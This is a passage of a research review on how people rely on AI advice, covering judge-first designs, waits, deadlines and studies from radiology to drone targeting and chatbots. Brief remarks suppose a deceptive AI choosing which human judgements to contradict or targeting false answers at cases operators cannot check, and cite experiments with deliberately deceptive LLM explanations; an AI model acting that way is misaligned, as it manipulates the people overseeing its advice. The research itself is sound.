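Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first (14%) and 15 of the 76 who saw the advice first (20%) adopted the AI's verdict. The other wrong answers, 32 in the first group and 35 in the second, were all "medium". The false advice led more people to hedge than to agree with it. A task with only two possible answers can't show this, because an operator who is unsure still has to choose one.

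The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer testimony. The AI's assessment was false in three of the cases. Of those who judged first, 21% went along with at least one false assessment, compared with 24% of those who saw the advice first. About 30% of each group gave the right verdict in all three cases after seeing the AI's assessment.

Agudo and colleagues don't report how often people rejected correct assessments, so their experiments give no direct rate of under-reliance. They do compare judgements people made while the AI's assessment was off the screen. In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who had already seen the AI's correct assessments judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of people who hadn't seen them. There was no such difference in the larger second experiment.

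### Evidence that judging first can help

The most favourable result comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025), published in *Management Science*. Physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. Some received AI advice after an initial diagnosis, some together with the clinical information, and some received none. Diagnoses were most accurate when the advice came after the initial diagnosis and least accurate without it.

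Physicians who had diagnosed first were also better at telling correct from incorrect advice, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. Greater wariness alone could not produce this pattern. The researchers attribute the benefit to physicians processing the clinical information more thoroughly and engaging more closely with the AI's reasoning. Thinking aloud may also have helped, since a physician who has just explained a diagnosis has reasons ready to compare with the AI's. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, had only a list of ticked boxes and the AI's confidence scores.

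Other experiments found no overall advantage. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In one experiment, people answered first and saw the AI's opinion only if it disagreed with theirs. They switched to the AI's answer in 43.58% of these disagreements, and their overall accuracy was no different from when the advice appeared with the faces. The participants were probably less accurate than the AI, and if so, most of their refusals to switch were under-reliance.

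In another of their experiments, 80 people could look at the faces and then request the AI's opinion, which they did on 27% of pairs. Compared with advice that was always visible, advice on request made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right and perhaps slightly more accurate when it was wrong. The model predicts the same trade-off for any advice that reaches fewer decisions.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found weak evidence that clinicians do better when advice comes first. They gave 70 clinicians written cases and a system based on the language model GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders could be chance, but the advice-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next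 steps. When the AI's opinion came second, scores on those decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The researchers did not divide the results by whether the AI was right, so these figures are not rates of overreliance or under-reliance. Still, the 12 cases show that advice can worsen a decision that a clinician has already written down.

The trial also found a problem that arises only when the AI can read the operator's answer. The researchers examined 58 cases, half from each group. When the clinician went first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI may have been anchoring on the clinician. A second opinion influenced by the first is less likely to correct it, and a deceptive system with the same access could choose which judgements to contradict.

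### People who judged first and still gave way

The strongest evidence against relying on a prior judgement comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which reports two simulations of drone warfare, with 135 and 423 participants. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol. With no time limit, participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence.

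Then a robot gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as fallible, and it disagreed with participants at random on half the trials. Participants chose again, rated their confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile, without ever learning whether they had been right.

Participants had recorded their judgement without time pressure, yet they reversed it in 58.3% of disagreements with the robot in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. When it agreed, participants almost never changed their answer.

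We can calculate the rates of overreliance and under-reliance from these figures if we assume that initial answers were as accurate on disagreement trials as on the rest. In the first experiment, people would have abandoned about 53% of their right answers when the robot contradicted them and kept about 28% of their wrong answers when it correctly disagreed, so their first judgement retained some influence. In the second experiment, these rates would be 70% and 38%, which would mean that people abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite, so one of the published percentages may be wrong.

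Social pressure explains little of this. The humanoid robot spoke and reacted to people's choices with gestures and facial expressions, but in the second experiment people still reversed their choices in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed its opinion in a text box.

### Why some first judgements hold

Veterinary radiologists changed their answer in about 5% of disagreements with the AI, people matching faces did so in 44%, and participants in the drone-warfare simulations did so in 58% to 67%. All three groups judged before seeing the advice, so something other than that order must account for most of the difference.

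The studies differ in whether people could check the advice. The radiologists still had the X-ray in front of them. Holbrook's participants saw the landscape again but not the symbol, the only part that mattered, so they could check the robot's claim only against their memory. In the accumulation model, the drift is zero once the evidence has gone. Suppose memory leaves the total at +0.2, slightly in favour of the right answer, and false advice pushes it to −0.3. If the evidence is still on screen and the drift is 1, the operator answers correctly 77% of the time. If the evidence has gone, the formula reduces to (a + x0) / 2a, and the figure is 35%. A real operator without evidence would probably choose the answer the total already favours, which is the wrong one here.

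Recording a judgement doesn't help much if the operator thinks it is little better than a guess. In the first of Holbrook's experiments, people who reversed their answer after the robot disagreed had initially been 49% confident on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs. In the second, participants rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves, by 3.78 to 2.85 on a five-point scale. Switching would have been sensible if they had been right about that, but the robot's answers were random, and without feedback participants had no good way to discover this.

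People do not always give in to advice on difficult cases, however. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists (specialists in rehabilitation medicine) diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. Giving their own diagnosis first helped them on cases of medium difficulty but could make them less accurate on difficult ones. The researchers argue that advice that openly contradicts a recorded diagnosis threatens an expert's professional identity and so provokes resistance. When unsure, senior specialists may reject AI advice that lay participants may defer to, even though good advice is most useful to the specialists on those cases.

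The experiments also differ in how much effort it takes to change an answer. The radiologists' provisional answers stood unless they went back and altered them one finding at a time, which favoured the first judgement. Holbrook's participants chose afresh on every trial, so reversing an answer took no more effort than repeating it, and neither the first judgement nor the AI had an advantage. In Agudo's experiments, the screen showed the AI's verdict for confirmation, and people who wanted to restore their own had to click "modify" and enter it again, which favoured the AI.

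Because the tasks and participants also differ, we can't tell from this comparison how much the screen design contributes. A direct test could keep Holbrook's task and change only the second screen. One group would see its first answer already selected, another would see the robot's answer selected, and a third would have to choose again from scratch. Repeating all three versions with the missing symbol restored would show whether the default still matters when people can check the advice.

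## What operators do while they wait

An operator who has to record an answer before the advice appears must first judge the case, but one who is only made to wait need not. Waiting protects a baggage screener from a wrong mark only if she uses the time to learn something about the bag or then compares the mark with the image more carefully because of the wait.

### How much extra looking can help

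The accumulation model gives a benchmark for what a well-used wait could achieve. Suppose an operator looks at an image for a fixed time t and then picks whichever answer her running total of evidence favours. With drift v and noise of unit size:

P(right) = Φ(v√t)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy depends on the square root of time, so each extra second adds less than the one before.

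Now suppose an AI that is right 75% of the time gives its answer when she finishes looking. The odds that it is right are three to one, so an ideal operator rejects its answer only when her own evidence favours the other answer by more than three to one. With z = v√t, she rejects wrong advice with probability Φ(z − ln 3 / (2z)) and right advice with probability Φ(−z − ln 3 / (2z)).

| Image and looking time | Accuracy alone | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
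|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, 1 second | 70% | 30% | 6% |
| Readable, 2 seconds | 77% | 50% | 7% |
| Readable, 4 seconds | 85% | 70% | 6% |
| Almost unreadable, 1 second | 52% | almost never | almost never |
| Almost unreadable, 4 seconds | 54% | almost never | almost never |

On the readable image, an extra three seconds of looking more than doubles the share of wrong advice the operator rejects, and she rejects no more of the right advice. If she had just become warier, she would reject more of both. On the almost unreadable image, the extra time doesn't help, and she is right to follow the AI every time.

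Real operators will usually gain less than this. The model assumes that they look throughout the wait and that a still image keeps providing new evidence, but a person may have seen all she is going to see after two seconds.

### Slow algorithms in simple visual tasks

The idea that a slow AI helps people judge its advice goes back largely to Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. They suggest that a slower answer may be worth having when an algorithm advises on something as important as parole. They were responding to the usual assumption that software should answer as fast as possible, which makes sense for a word processor.

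In a series of online and in-person studies, separate groups of people did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from a faster or a slower algorithm. When the algorithm was slower, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less", a pattern that greater wariness can't explain.

The researchers also interviewed the in-person participants, many of whom said they had used the wait to think about the task, how they and the algorithm each arrived at an estimate, and how the two compared. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park's (2020) thesis on this work, describes the wait as a chance for deliberate thinking. The interviews make that explanation plausible, but the researchers did not interview the online participants, and people in a laboratory may concentrate harder during a pause than people working alone at home.

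The result is about telling good algorithms from bad ones, which is a different problem from telling one algorithm's good recommendations from its bad ones. Someone who notices that an algorithm's estimates are often far from her own can decide to discount everything it tells her. That strategy would not have worked for the drone operators, because both of their AIs were right most of the time and discounting every cue would have done more harm than good. They needed to recognise the occasional false cue. A wait might help people judge an adviser overall without helping them catch its rare mistakes.

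### Thirty seconds of "processing"

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested how a wait affects the second kind of error. Participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to use instead, and it was right about what to remove on nine of the 12 scored questions in each block.

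People could catch the AI's mistakes. It listed the ingredients it had recognised, and when it was wrong, it had overlooked the one with the most carbohydrates. Anyone who had looked at the photograph could notice that rice, for example, was missing from the list.

Two of the designs showed the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Three others were what the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, meaning features that interrupt a quick decision and push people to think:

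- In the wait design, people saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- In the on-demand design, they had to click a button to see it.
- In the update design, they answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.

Another group worked without an AI. The analysis covers 199 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person tried two designs.

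| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Three forcing designs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 points. People without an AI chose correctly on 49% of the questions where the AI was wrong, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy barely changed, however, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. Calculated from the published averages, accuracy on those questions was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with the forcing designs.

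The forcing designs made people somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, as well as more reluctant to accept either. With immediate advice, people chose the AI's ingredient 72% of the time when it was right and 64% when it was wrong, a gap of 8 points. With the forcing designs, the gap was 19 points. Where accepting a wrong suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a correct one, as in a decision to fire on a vehicle, it would be worth rejecting more correct suggestions to accept fewer wrong ones.

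Buçinca and colleagues report these figures for the three forcing designs together, not for the 30-second wait alone. They found no significant differences among the three, but the experiment was too small to show that the wait worked as well as the others. It recorded 663 answers to wrong suggestions across the five designs with an AI, or about 130 per design, from roughly 44 people each. Even if all the answers were independent, two designs would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If overreliance had been 56% with the wait and 44% with each of the other two, the average would still be 48%, and the test could easily have missed that the wait was less than half as effective as the others.

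We don't know what people did during the 30-second wait. Buçinca and colleagues expected them to form a hypothesis and then check whether the AI's explanation supported it. Some probably did, but a block of 13 questions contained six and a half minutes of waiting, in a study that took 15 minutes on average, and Mechanical Turk workers have reason to fill such gaps with other paid work. Asking for a provisional answer at the end of each wait would have shown who had formed a hypothesis, but it would also have turned the wait into a version of the update design.

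### What forced thinking cost and who gained from it

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice, by 2.95 to 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but both differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people handled the AI's wrong suggestions best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose the design its users preferred would therefore tend to pick one that left them more exposed to the AI's errors.

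The researchers also used four questions to measure *need for cognition*, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They then split participants into two groups at the median score.

| | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: followed wrong advice | 77% | 57% |
| High need for cognition: correct despite wrong advice | 8% | 29% |
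| Low need for cognition: followed wrong advice | 50% | 37% |
| Low need for cognition: correct despite wrong advice | 9% | 26% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefited people who like to think. The figures for complete answers, with both ingredients right, support this conclusion. On wrong suggestions, the high group rose from 2% to 11% and the low group only from 3% to about 6%. But the two groups gained almost equally on the ingredient to remove, by 21 and 17 points. The fall in overreliance was statistically significant only in the high group, but this does not establish that the groups differ. The low group also followed wrong advice less often to begin with, mainly because it made more mistakes of its own.

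The forcing designs, which made people think, may have helped the high group more than the low group. But the high group's trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with these designs, while the low group's stayed at 3.93.

### What later studies found about the time itself

Designers have since adopted the idea that a pause encourages thought, often under the name "positive friction". Newer evidence suggests that a pause alone does little to make people think.

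*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which people stated a belief, saw an AI's recommendation and could then move a slider to revise the belief. How long they took over their first answer did not predict whether they revised it or by how much. People who took longer after seeing the recommendation did revise more, though part of the reason may be that moving a slider takes time.

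This result is weak evidence against a deliberate delay, because people chose how long to take. They probably spent longer on questions they found hard, and uncertainty would have made them more willing to take advice. That could have offset a real benefit from thinking. The result does rule out using a long first response as a simple sign that an operator will resist misleading advice.

Many people will decide during the wait if the task lets them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) gave participants timed medical cases in which they could observe for a while before the AI's recommendation appeared. In 139 cases they settled on an answer before seeing the recommendation, and 88 of those answers were right. They switched after seeing it in only 30 cases, 15 times to a right answer and 15 times to a wrong one, so most of the 51 wrong answers stayed wrong. Under-reliance can explain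 some of these errors, in cases where the recommendation was correct.

The length of the wait also affects what people can do during it. According to older software guidelines summarised in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), a delay of about one second preserves the user's train of thought, attention begins to drift after about ten seconds, and people are likely to switch to something else by about 15. The drone experiment's slow AI took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds, which is too short for people to check a phone or reflect on how an algorithm works. Buçinca's 30 seconds were long enough for both. Findings from one of these delays are therefore weak evidence about the other.

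Tan and colleagues gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with a chat assistant that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each answer. The wait changed how people rated the answers but had no detectable effect on logged behaviour, such as how often they wrote, edited or copied text. According to ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You*, some participants used the pause to plan their next query, which is not the same as preparing to check the next answer. The tasks, such as inventing a slogan, also had no single wrong answer to catch.

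A pause can even accompany overreliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) grouped people by how they acted while working with a chatbot. In one pattern, people were idle on the task page for a long time, then typed and deleted text on the chatbot's page. This pattern appeared among people who relied heavily on wrong answers and never in the groups with low overreliance. The researchers interpret the pause as a sign that people were mentally engaged and questioning the chatbot's answers or their own prompts.

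One participant had argued with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". People like this had noticed that something might be wrong, but they took their doubts back to the chatbot that had misled them and didn't look for outside evidence. The pause may not have contributed to their failure, since people are likely to pause most on the questions that confuse them. Still, the participants who hesitated were the most misled, so it is hard to argue that hesitation protects people.

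*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that time to work independently did help when people had enough of it. Participants wrote essays using source documents and got access to a language model at different points. Among those with plenty of time, the people who got access late preserved their performance best and used more of the documents. Late access brought hardly any benefit when time was too short. A useful wait may require both material to work on and enough time to use it.

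An experiment could test this by delaying a baggage scanner's mark by, say, five seconds. During the delay, one group would see the X-ray image, another would see a blank screen, and a third would see the image while doing an unrelated counting task. If the benefit comes from examining the image, only the first group should reject more wrong marks than people who get the mark immediately. If a pause is enough to stop people answering automatically, the blank-screen group should improve too.

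### Nothing to check against

Extra time to think is of little use to someone who has no evidence to think about. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) provides an example, although its subject was when people choose to consult a decision aid. Participants, who were psychology students in Sydney, watched a cloud of 300 moving dots and judged whether the dots that moved together were drifting left or right. On easy trials 20% or 25% of the dots moved together, compared with only 1% or 2% on hard trials. During training, without the algorithm's help, people were right on about 94% of the easy trials and 53% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%.

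In two of the experiments, people could press a key to request an algorithm's opinion. A loading circle turned for one second, and then an arrow pointed left or right. The researchers told participants that the arrow was correct 70% of the time on easy and hard trials alike.

On easy trials, people who had asked for the arrow almost always agreed with it when it was right and overruled it much more often when it was wrong. On hard trials, they followed it at least 83% of the time on average, whether it was right or wrong. The wait and the algorithm were the same on easy and hard trials, but the dots gave people a reason to disagree only on the easy ones.

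The dots also froze during the loading second, so people saw nothing new while they waited. On the hard trials, the image in the model is almost unreadable, so a longer wait with moving dots would hardly have helped. It was reasonable to follow the arrow on those trials, since it was right far more often than people were. They followed nearly all of its errors because they could not have recognised them. To reduce errors, a designer would have to give people better evidence, such as a sharper image or a second sensor.

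This limits how much a delay can help in the situations where people most want advice. A drone operator asks for help with a dim, distant shape, not with a tank parked in the open. If the shape stays dim throughout the wait, she will know no more about it when the AI's answer arrives than she did at the start.

### When the advice comes with a false argument

Unlike a coloured reticle or an arrow, a language model can give reasons for its advice. The operator then has to judge those reasons as well as the advice itself. More time may help her find a flaw in the reasoning, or it may only give her longer to be persuaded by it.

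Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied such arguments in a preregistered online experiment with 589 people. Each person rated 20 statements on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, the AI said whether the statement was true or false, and the person could revise the rating. Some people rated trivia and others rated news headlines. The AI gave only the true or false label to some people and added an explanation for others. Everyone received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback.

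Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong labels alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations, but part of that difference could come from people's initial beliefs. If people already leaned towards the truth, an honest explanation had less room to move them. The comparison with wrong labels does not have this problem, because both kinds of feedback pushed people towards the same wrong answer.

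Everyone in this experiment had rated the statement before the AI gave its opinion, so a prior judgement did not prevent the effect. Danry and colleagues also found that *cognitive reflection*, the tendency to question one's first intuition, did not necessarily reduce the influence of deceptive explanations. The experiment did not vary how much time people had to think, so it did not directly test the effect of a pause. But if people who habitually reflect are still vulnerable, a compulsory pause seems unlikely to solve the problem for everyone else.

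People found explanations less credible when the logic was invalid, meaning that the reasons would not support the conclusion even if they were true. This suggests that a wait could help people spot false arguments with invalid logic. Suppose software marks a suitcase as a threat and adds that the dense block beside the battery is plastic explosive. The conclusion follows from the reason, so the screener can only reject it by finding out what the block is. If the reason given were that the suitcase is heavy, a few seconds of thought would be enough to reject the argument, since she knows that most heavy suitcases are harmless.

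Danry and colleagues illustrate the harder case with an imagined chatbot that blames vaccine production for climate change. The chatbot says that lyophilisation (freeze-drying) and chromatography, which separates chemicals, give off carbon monoxide. Manufacturers do use both processes to make vaccines, but there is no evidence that either causes significant greenhouse gas emissions. A reader who thinks about the explanation for a minute may remember that some vaccines come as a dried powder, and so find it more convincing. A delay would help her reject it only if she had access to emissions figures and looked them up.

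The meal experiment falls between these cases. Its AI also gave reasons for wrong suggestions, as figures for carbohydrates and flavour, and these reasons depended on an ingredient the AI had missed. But the photograph showed the plate, so people could check the ingredients themselves. This may explain why forcing people to think helped, and it is a reason not to expect the same benefit from a pause before a chatbot describes events the reader never saw.

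### The wait as a price

A delay also affects whether people ask for advice when it is optional. Liang and colleagues chose the one-second loading time to represent what people give up when they stop to seek more information instead of acting at once. They suggest that although one second is trivial, the total delay over hundreds of trials may have discouraged people from using the algorithm fully.

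In the second experiment, people requested the arrow on 8% of easy trials and on 30% to 40% of hard ones, depending on their training. They were right on 61% of hard trials overall, while copying the arrow every time would have given 70%. Requesting the arrow on all 240 hard trials would have taken four minutes of loading. The average participant requested it on only about a third of them, which saved roughly two and a half minutes, but got about 22 fewer answers right than the algorithm would have.

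The delay was probably not the main reason people underused the advice. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of dots, the arrow appeared automatically and immediately on some trials. People still scored only 60% on hard trials with the arrow, because they often overruled it. The comparison is rough because that arrow only ever pointed left, but it suggests that people underuse advice even when it comes without a wait. Some participants told the researchers that they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and others may have hoped to improve with practice.

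Asking for the arrow may even have saved time. In the third experiment, Liang and colleagues told half of the participants that using the algorithm for the hard images would raise their score to 70% and let them finish sooner. This group requested the arrow on 56% of hard trials, compared with 47% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. If participants avoided asking because it felt burdensome, they did so even though it didn't lengthen the session.

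*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) presents evidence that waiting discourages real users from continuing a conversation. The study analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and compare the answers. Congestion at the companies that run the models, which was unrelated to the question asked, made some answers slower than others of the same length from the same model. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange reduced the share of visitors who asked a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of about 22%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of waits. Chen and colleagues found the same tendency in more than four million ChatGPT replies.

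A slow system may discourage follow-up questions, which are one way to check a doubtful answer. That loss is small, however, and questioning the same system again can make matters worse, as with the participant whose chatbot talked him out of his disagreement.

When people must wait for advice, they sensibly save their requests for the cases they can't judge alone. Given equal numbers of easy and hard trials, the request rates in Liang's second experiment imply that about four in five requests were for hard trials. Waiting therefore exposes fewer decisions to misleading advice, but these tend to be the ones where the operator has no grounds for rejecting it.

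Each request also gives the AI a clue about which images the operator can't read. Liang's algorithm didn't use these clues and made its errors at random, but a deceptive system could use them to give false answers only on those images.

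## How much time is left to check the advice

If the response window opens when the case appears, any delay before the advice comes out of the time for checking it:

time to check = response window − delay before the advice

In the drone task, an instant cue left operators the full 2.5 seconds to check it. The slow AI's cue left 0.9 to 1.6 seconds, and operators needed part of that to notice the colour and press a button.

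Without a deadline, delayed advice doesn't reduce the time available to check it. A baggage screener who can hold the belt for as long as she likes can examine a bag just as thoroughly whether the AI marks it late or instantly. In many jobs, the deadline applies to the work as a whole rather than to each decision. If the screener has to clear 300 bags an hour, she has an average of 12 seconds per bag. A five-second delay on every bag then leaves seven seconds for checking, unless she lets the queue grow.

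### Looking before and after the advice

Losing checking time may not matter if the operator has already used the delay to study the case. In the accumulation model, a moment of looking adds the same evidence whether it comes before or after the advice. Suppose a false cue shifts the running total by s towards the wrong answer, and the operator looks at the image for a total time t before choosing the answer that the total favours. Then:

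P(right despite a false cue) = Φ((vt − s) / √t)

The delay does not appear in this formula. A late false cue does as much harm as an instant one, as long as the operator looks throughout and still has time to take in the cue and respond. The total looking time makes a large difference, however. With v = 1 and s = 0.5:

| Total looking time | Right with no cue | Right with a correct cue | Right with a false cue |
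|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 96% | 86% |
| 1 | 84% | 93% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 92% | 50% |

A shorter deadline hurts the operator's performance most when the AI is wrong and hardly at all when it is right. This is because she has less evidence of her own to weigh against the AI's cue. An experimenter could mistake the effect for growing deference, but the cue has the same strength in every row.

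The model leaves out checks that an operator can't make until the advice arrives, such as reading an explanation or looking at the spot a marker points to. In the meal experiment, people could discover that the AI had overlooked the rice only after seeing its list of ingredients. A delay under a fixed deadline should do the most harm in tasks like this, because looking at the photograph before the advice arrives replaces only part of the check.

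### A chatbot that sometimes gives the tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how a deadline affects people who can consult a chatbot. Its three experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

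Participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The averages for people with access include the nearly half of puzzles on which they never opened the chatbot. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

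Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. This is close to blind compliance, and matching answers are equally weak evidence for it. The 79.8% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence, since its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, and people consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If those who consulted it would otherwise have been as accurate as everyone else, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 27 points. Most of the others who "followed" it would probably have made the same mistake alone.

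### What a 30-second limit changed

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the rest had no time limit. As a baseline, everyone solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the chatbot when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
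| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit lowered accuracy without AI by 14.3 points but did not raise overreliance. People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it about equally often with and without the limit.

These two results are easy to confuse, because hurried people did do worse when the chatbot was wrong. Among participants who consulted it at least twice, accuracy on those puzzles fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. But hurried people also did worse on their own. Measured against the baseline in the table, the wrong chatbot cost these participants about 27 points without a limit and 21 points with one. (The comparison is rough because the baseline covers everyone, including people who avoided the chatbot.)

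The time limit seems to have reduced how often people followed correct answers, although the data don't firmly establish that it affected correct and wrong answers differently. Part of the drop may come from Shaw and Nave counting timeouts as incorrect answers, and intuition may explain more of it. If a hurried person opens the chatbot, ignores it and enters the first answer that comes to mind, that answer will differ from the chatbot's when the chatbot is correct and match it when the chatbot is wrong. The rate of following wrong answers could therefore stay high even if the chatbot had less influence.

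Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and concluded that time pressure did increase surrender. They looked only at puzzles where people had consulted a wrong chatbot. Under the time limit, people rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 6.2% of the time, about 12 points less than without the limit. They rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong 13.8% of the time, about 8 points more. People therefore followed the wrong answer only about 4 points more often. Shaw and Nave report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender, but this ratio appears to compare following the chatbot with rejecting it and solving the puzzle. It mostly reflects people who rejected the chatbot's answer and then ran out of time to find the right one.

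The 30 seconds also had to cover reading the puzzle, typing a question, waiting for the chatbot and entering an answer. A slower chatbot would have used more of this time, but Shaw and Nave did not vary its speed.

### Rewards and feedback

People can check advice better even without extra time. The third experiment had 450 participants and no time limit. About half of them earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

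This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so general wariness doesn't explain the difference. Buçinca's forcing designs, by contrast, seem to have reduced overreliance partly by making people less likely to follow advice in general, including good advice.

Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy considerably. People with rewards and feedback got 64.2% right without the chatbot and 45.5% when it was wrong, a drop of about 19 points. The other group fell from 42.4% to 30.7%, a drop of about 12 points. The rewarded group did better in every condition, but its accuracy also had more room to fall because it started higher.

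The same people received both the rewards and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which one helped. The feedback probably mattered a good deal, since it let people discover that the chatbot was often wrong.

### A countdown for pathologists

In the pathology experiment where 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. This matched the average time per image of the fastest person in the pilot study (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*). The image blurred once three-quarters of the time had passed, but late answers still counted. The advice was instant, as the AI's estimate appeared with the image, but the experts had given their own estimates two weeks earlier.

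The timer did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counted 19 such cases in 280 estimates with the timer and 19 in 280 without it. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a certain DNA test. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a rise from 7% to about 11%.

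The timer may have made these errors larger. When the AI overturned a correct judgement, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the timer and 19.4 without it. Each condition had 19 such cases, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 21 points.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how much the advice counted, using a model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the timer to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The researchers conclude that hurried experts relied more on the AI.

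Another possible explanation is that the timer made the earlier estimates noisier. The same images were timed in both rounds, so experts also hurried their earlier estimates for them, and they were less accurate on these images. A noisier earlier estimate is worse at predicting what the expert would have thought two weeks later, so it would get less weight in the model even if the expert deferred to the AI no more than before.

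Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists usually feel time pressure from the number of specimens they have to examine, not from a countdown on each one. Like the screener with 300 bags an hour, they can take longer over a difficult case and make up the time on easy ones.

### Deadlines that people beat by too much

A time limit can make people check advice less than they have time to. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each review, saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their answer. The AI was wrong on half the reviews. For some reviews, participants earned a $0.50 bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

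People took about 30 seconds per review without the time limit, so they could have kept that pace and met most of the deadlines. Instead, they rushed and finished in 20 seconds on average.

Among participants who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT, the time limit made people worse both at using correct advice to fix their mistakes and at keeping correct answers when the AI was wrong. The effect was less clear without these explanations, perhaps because there was less to read. ChatGPT could produce an explanation for either verdict, so reading one carefully would not always have exposed an error. People also had little knowledge of their own to rely on, since unaided accuracy on this task is about 55%.

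### Hurried people keep the answer they started with

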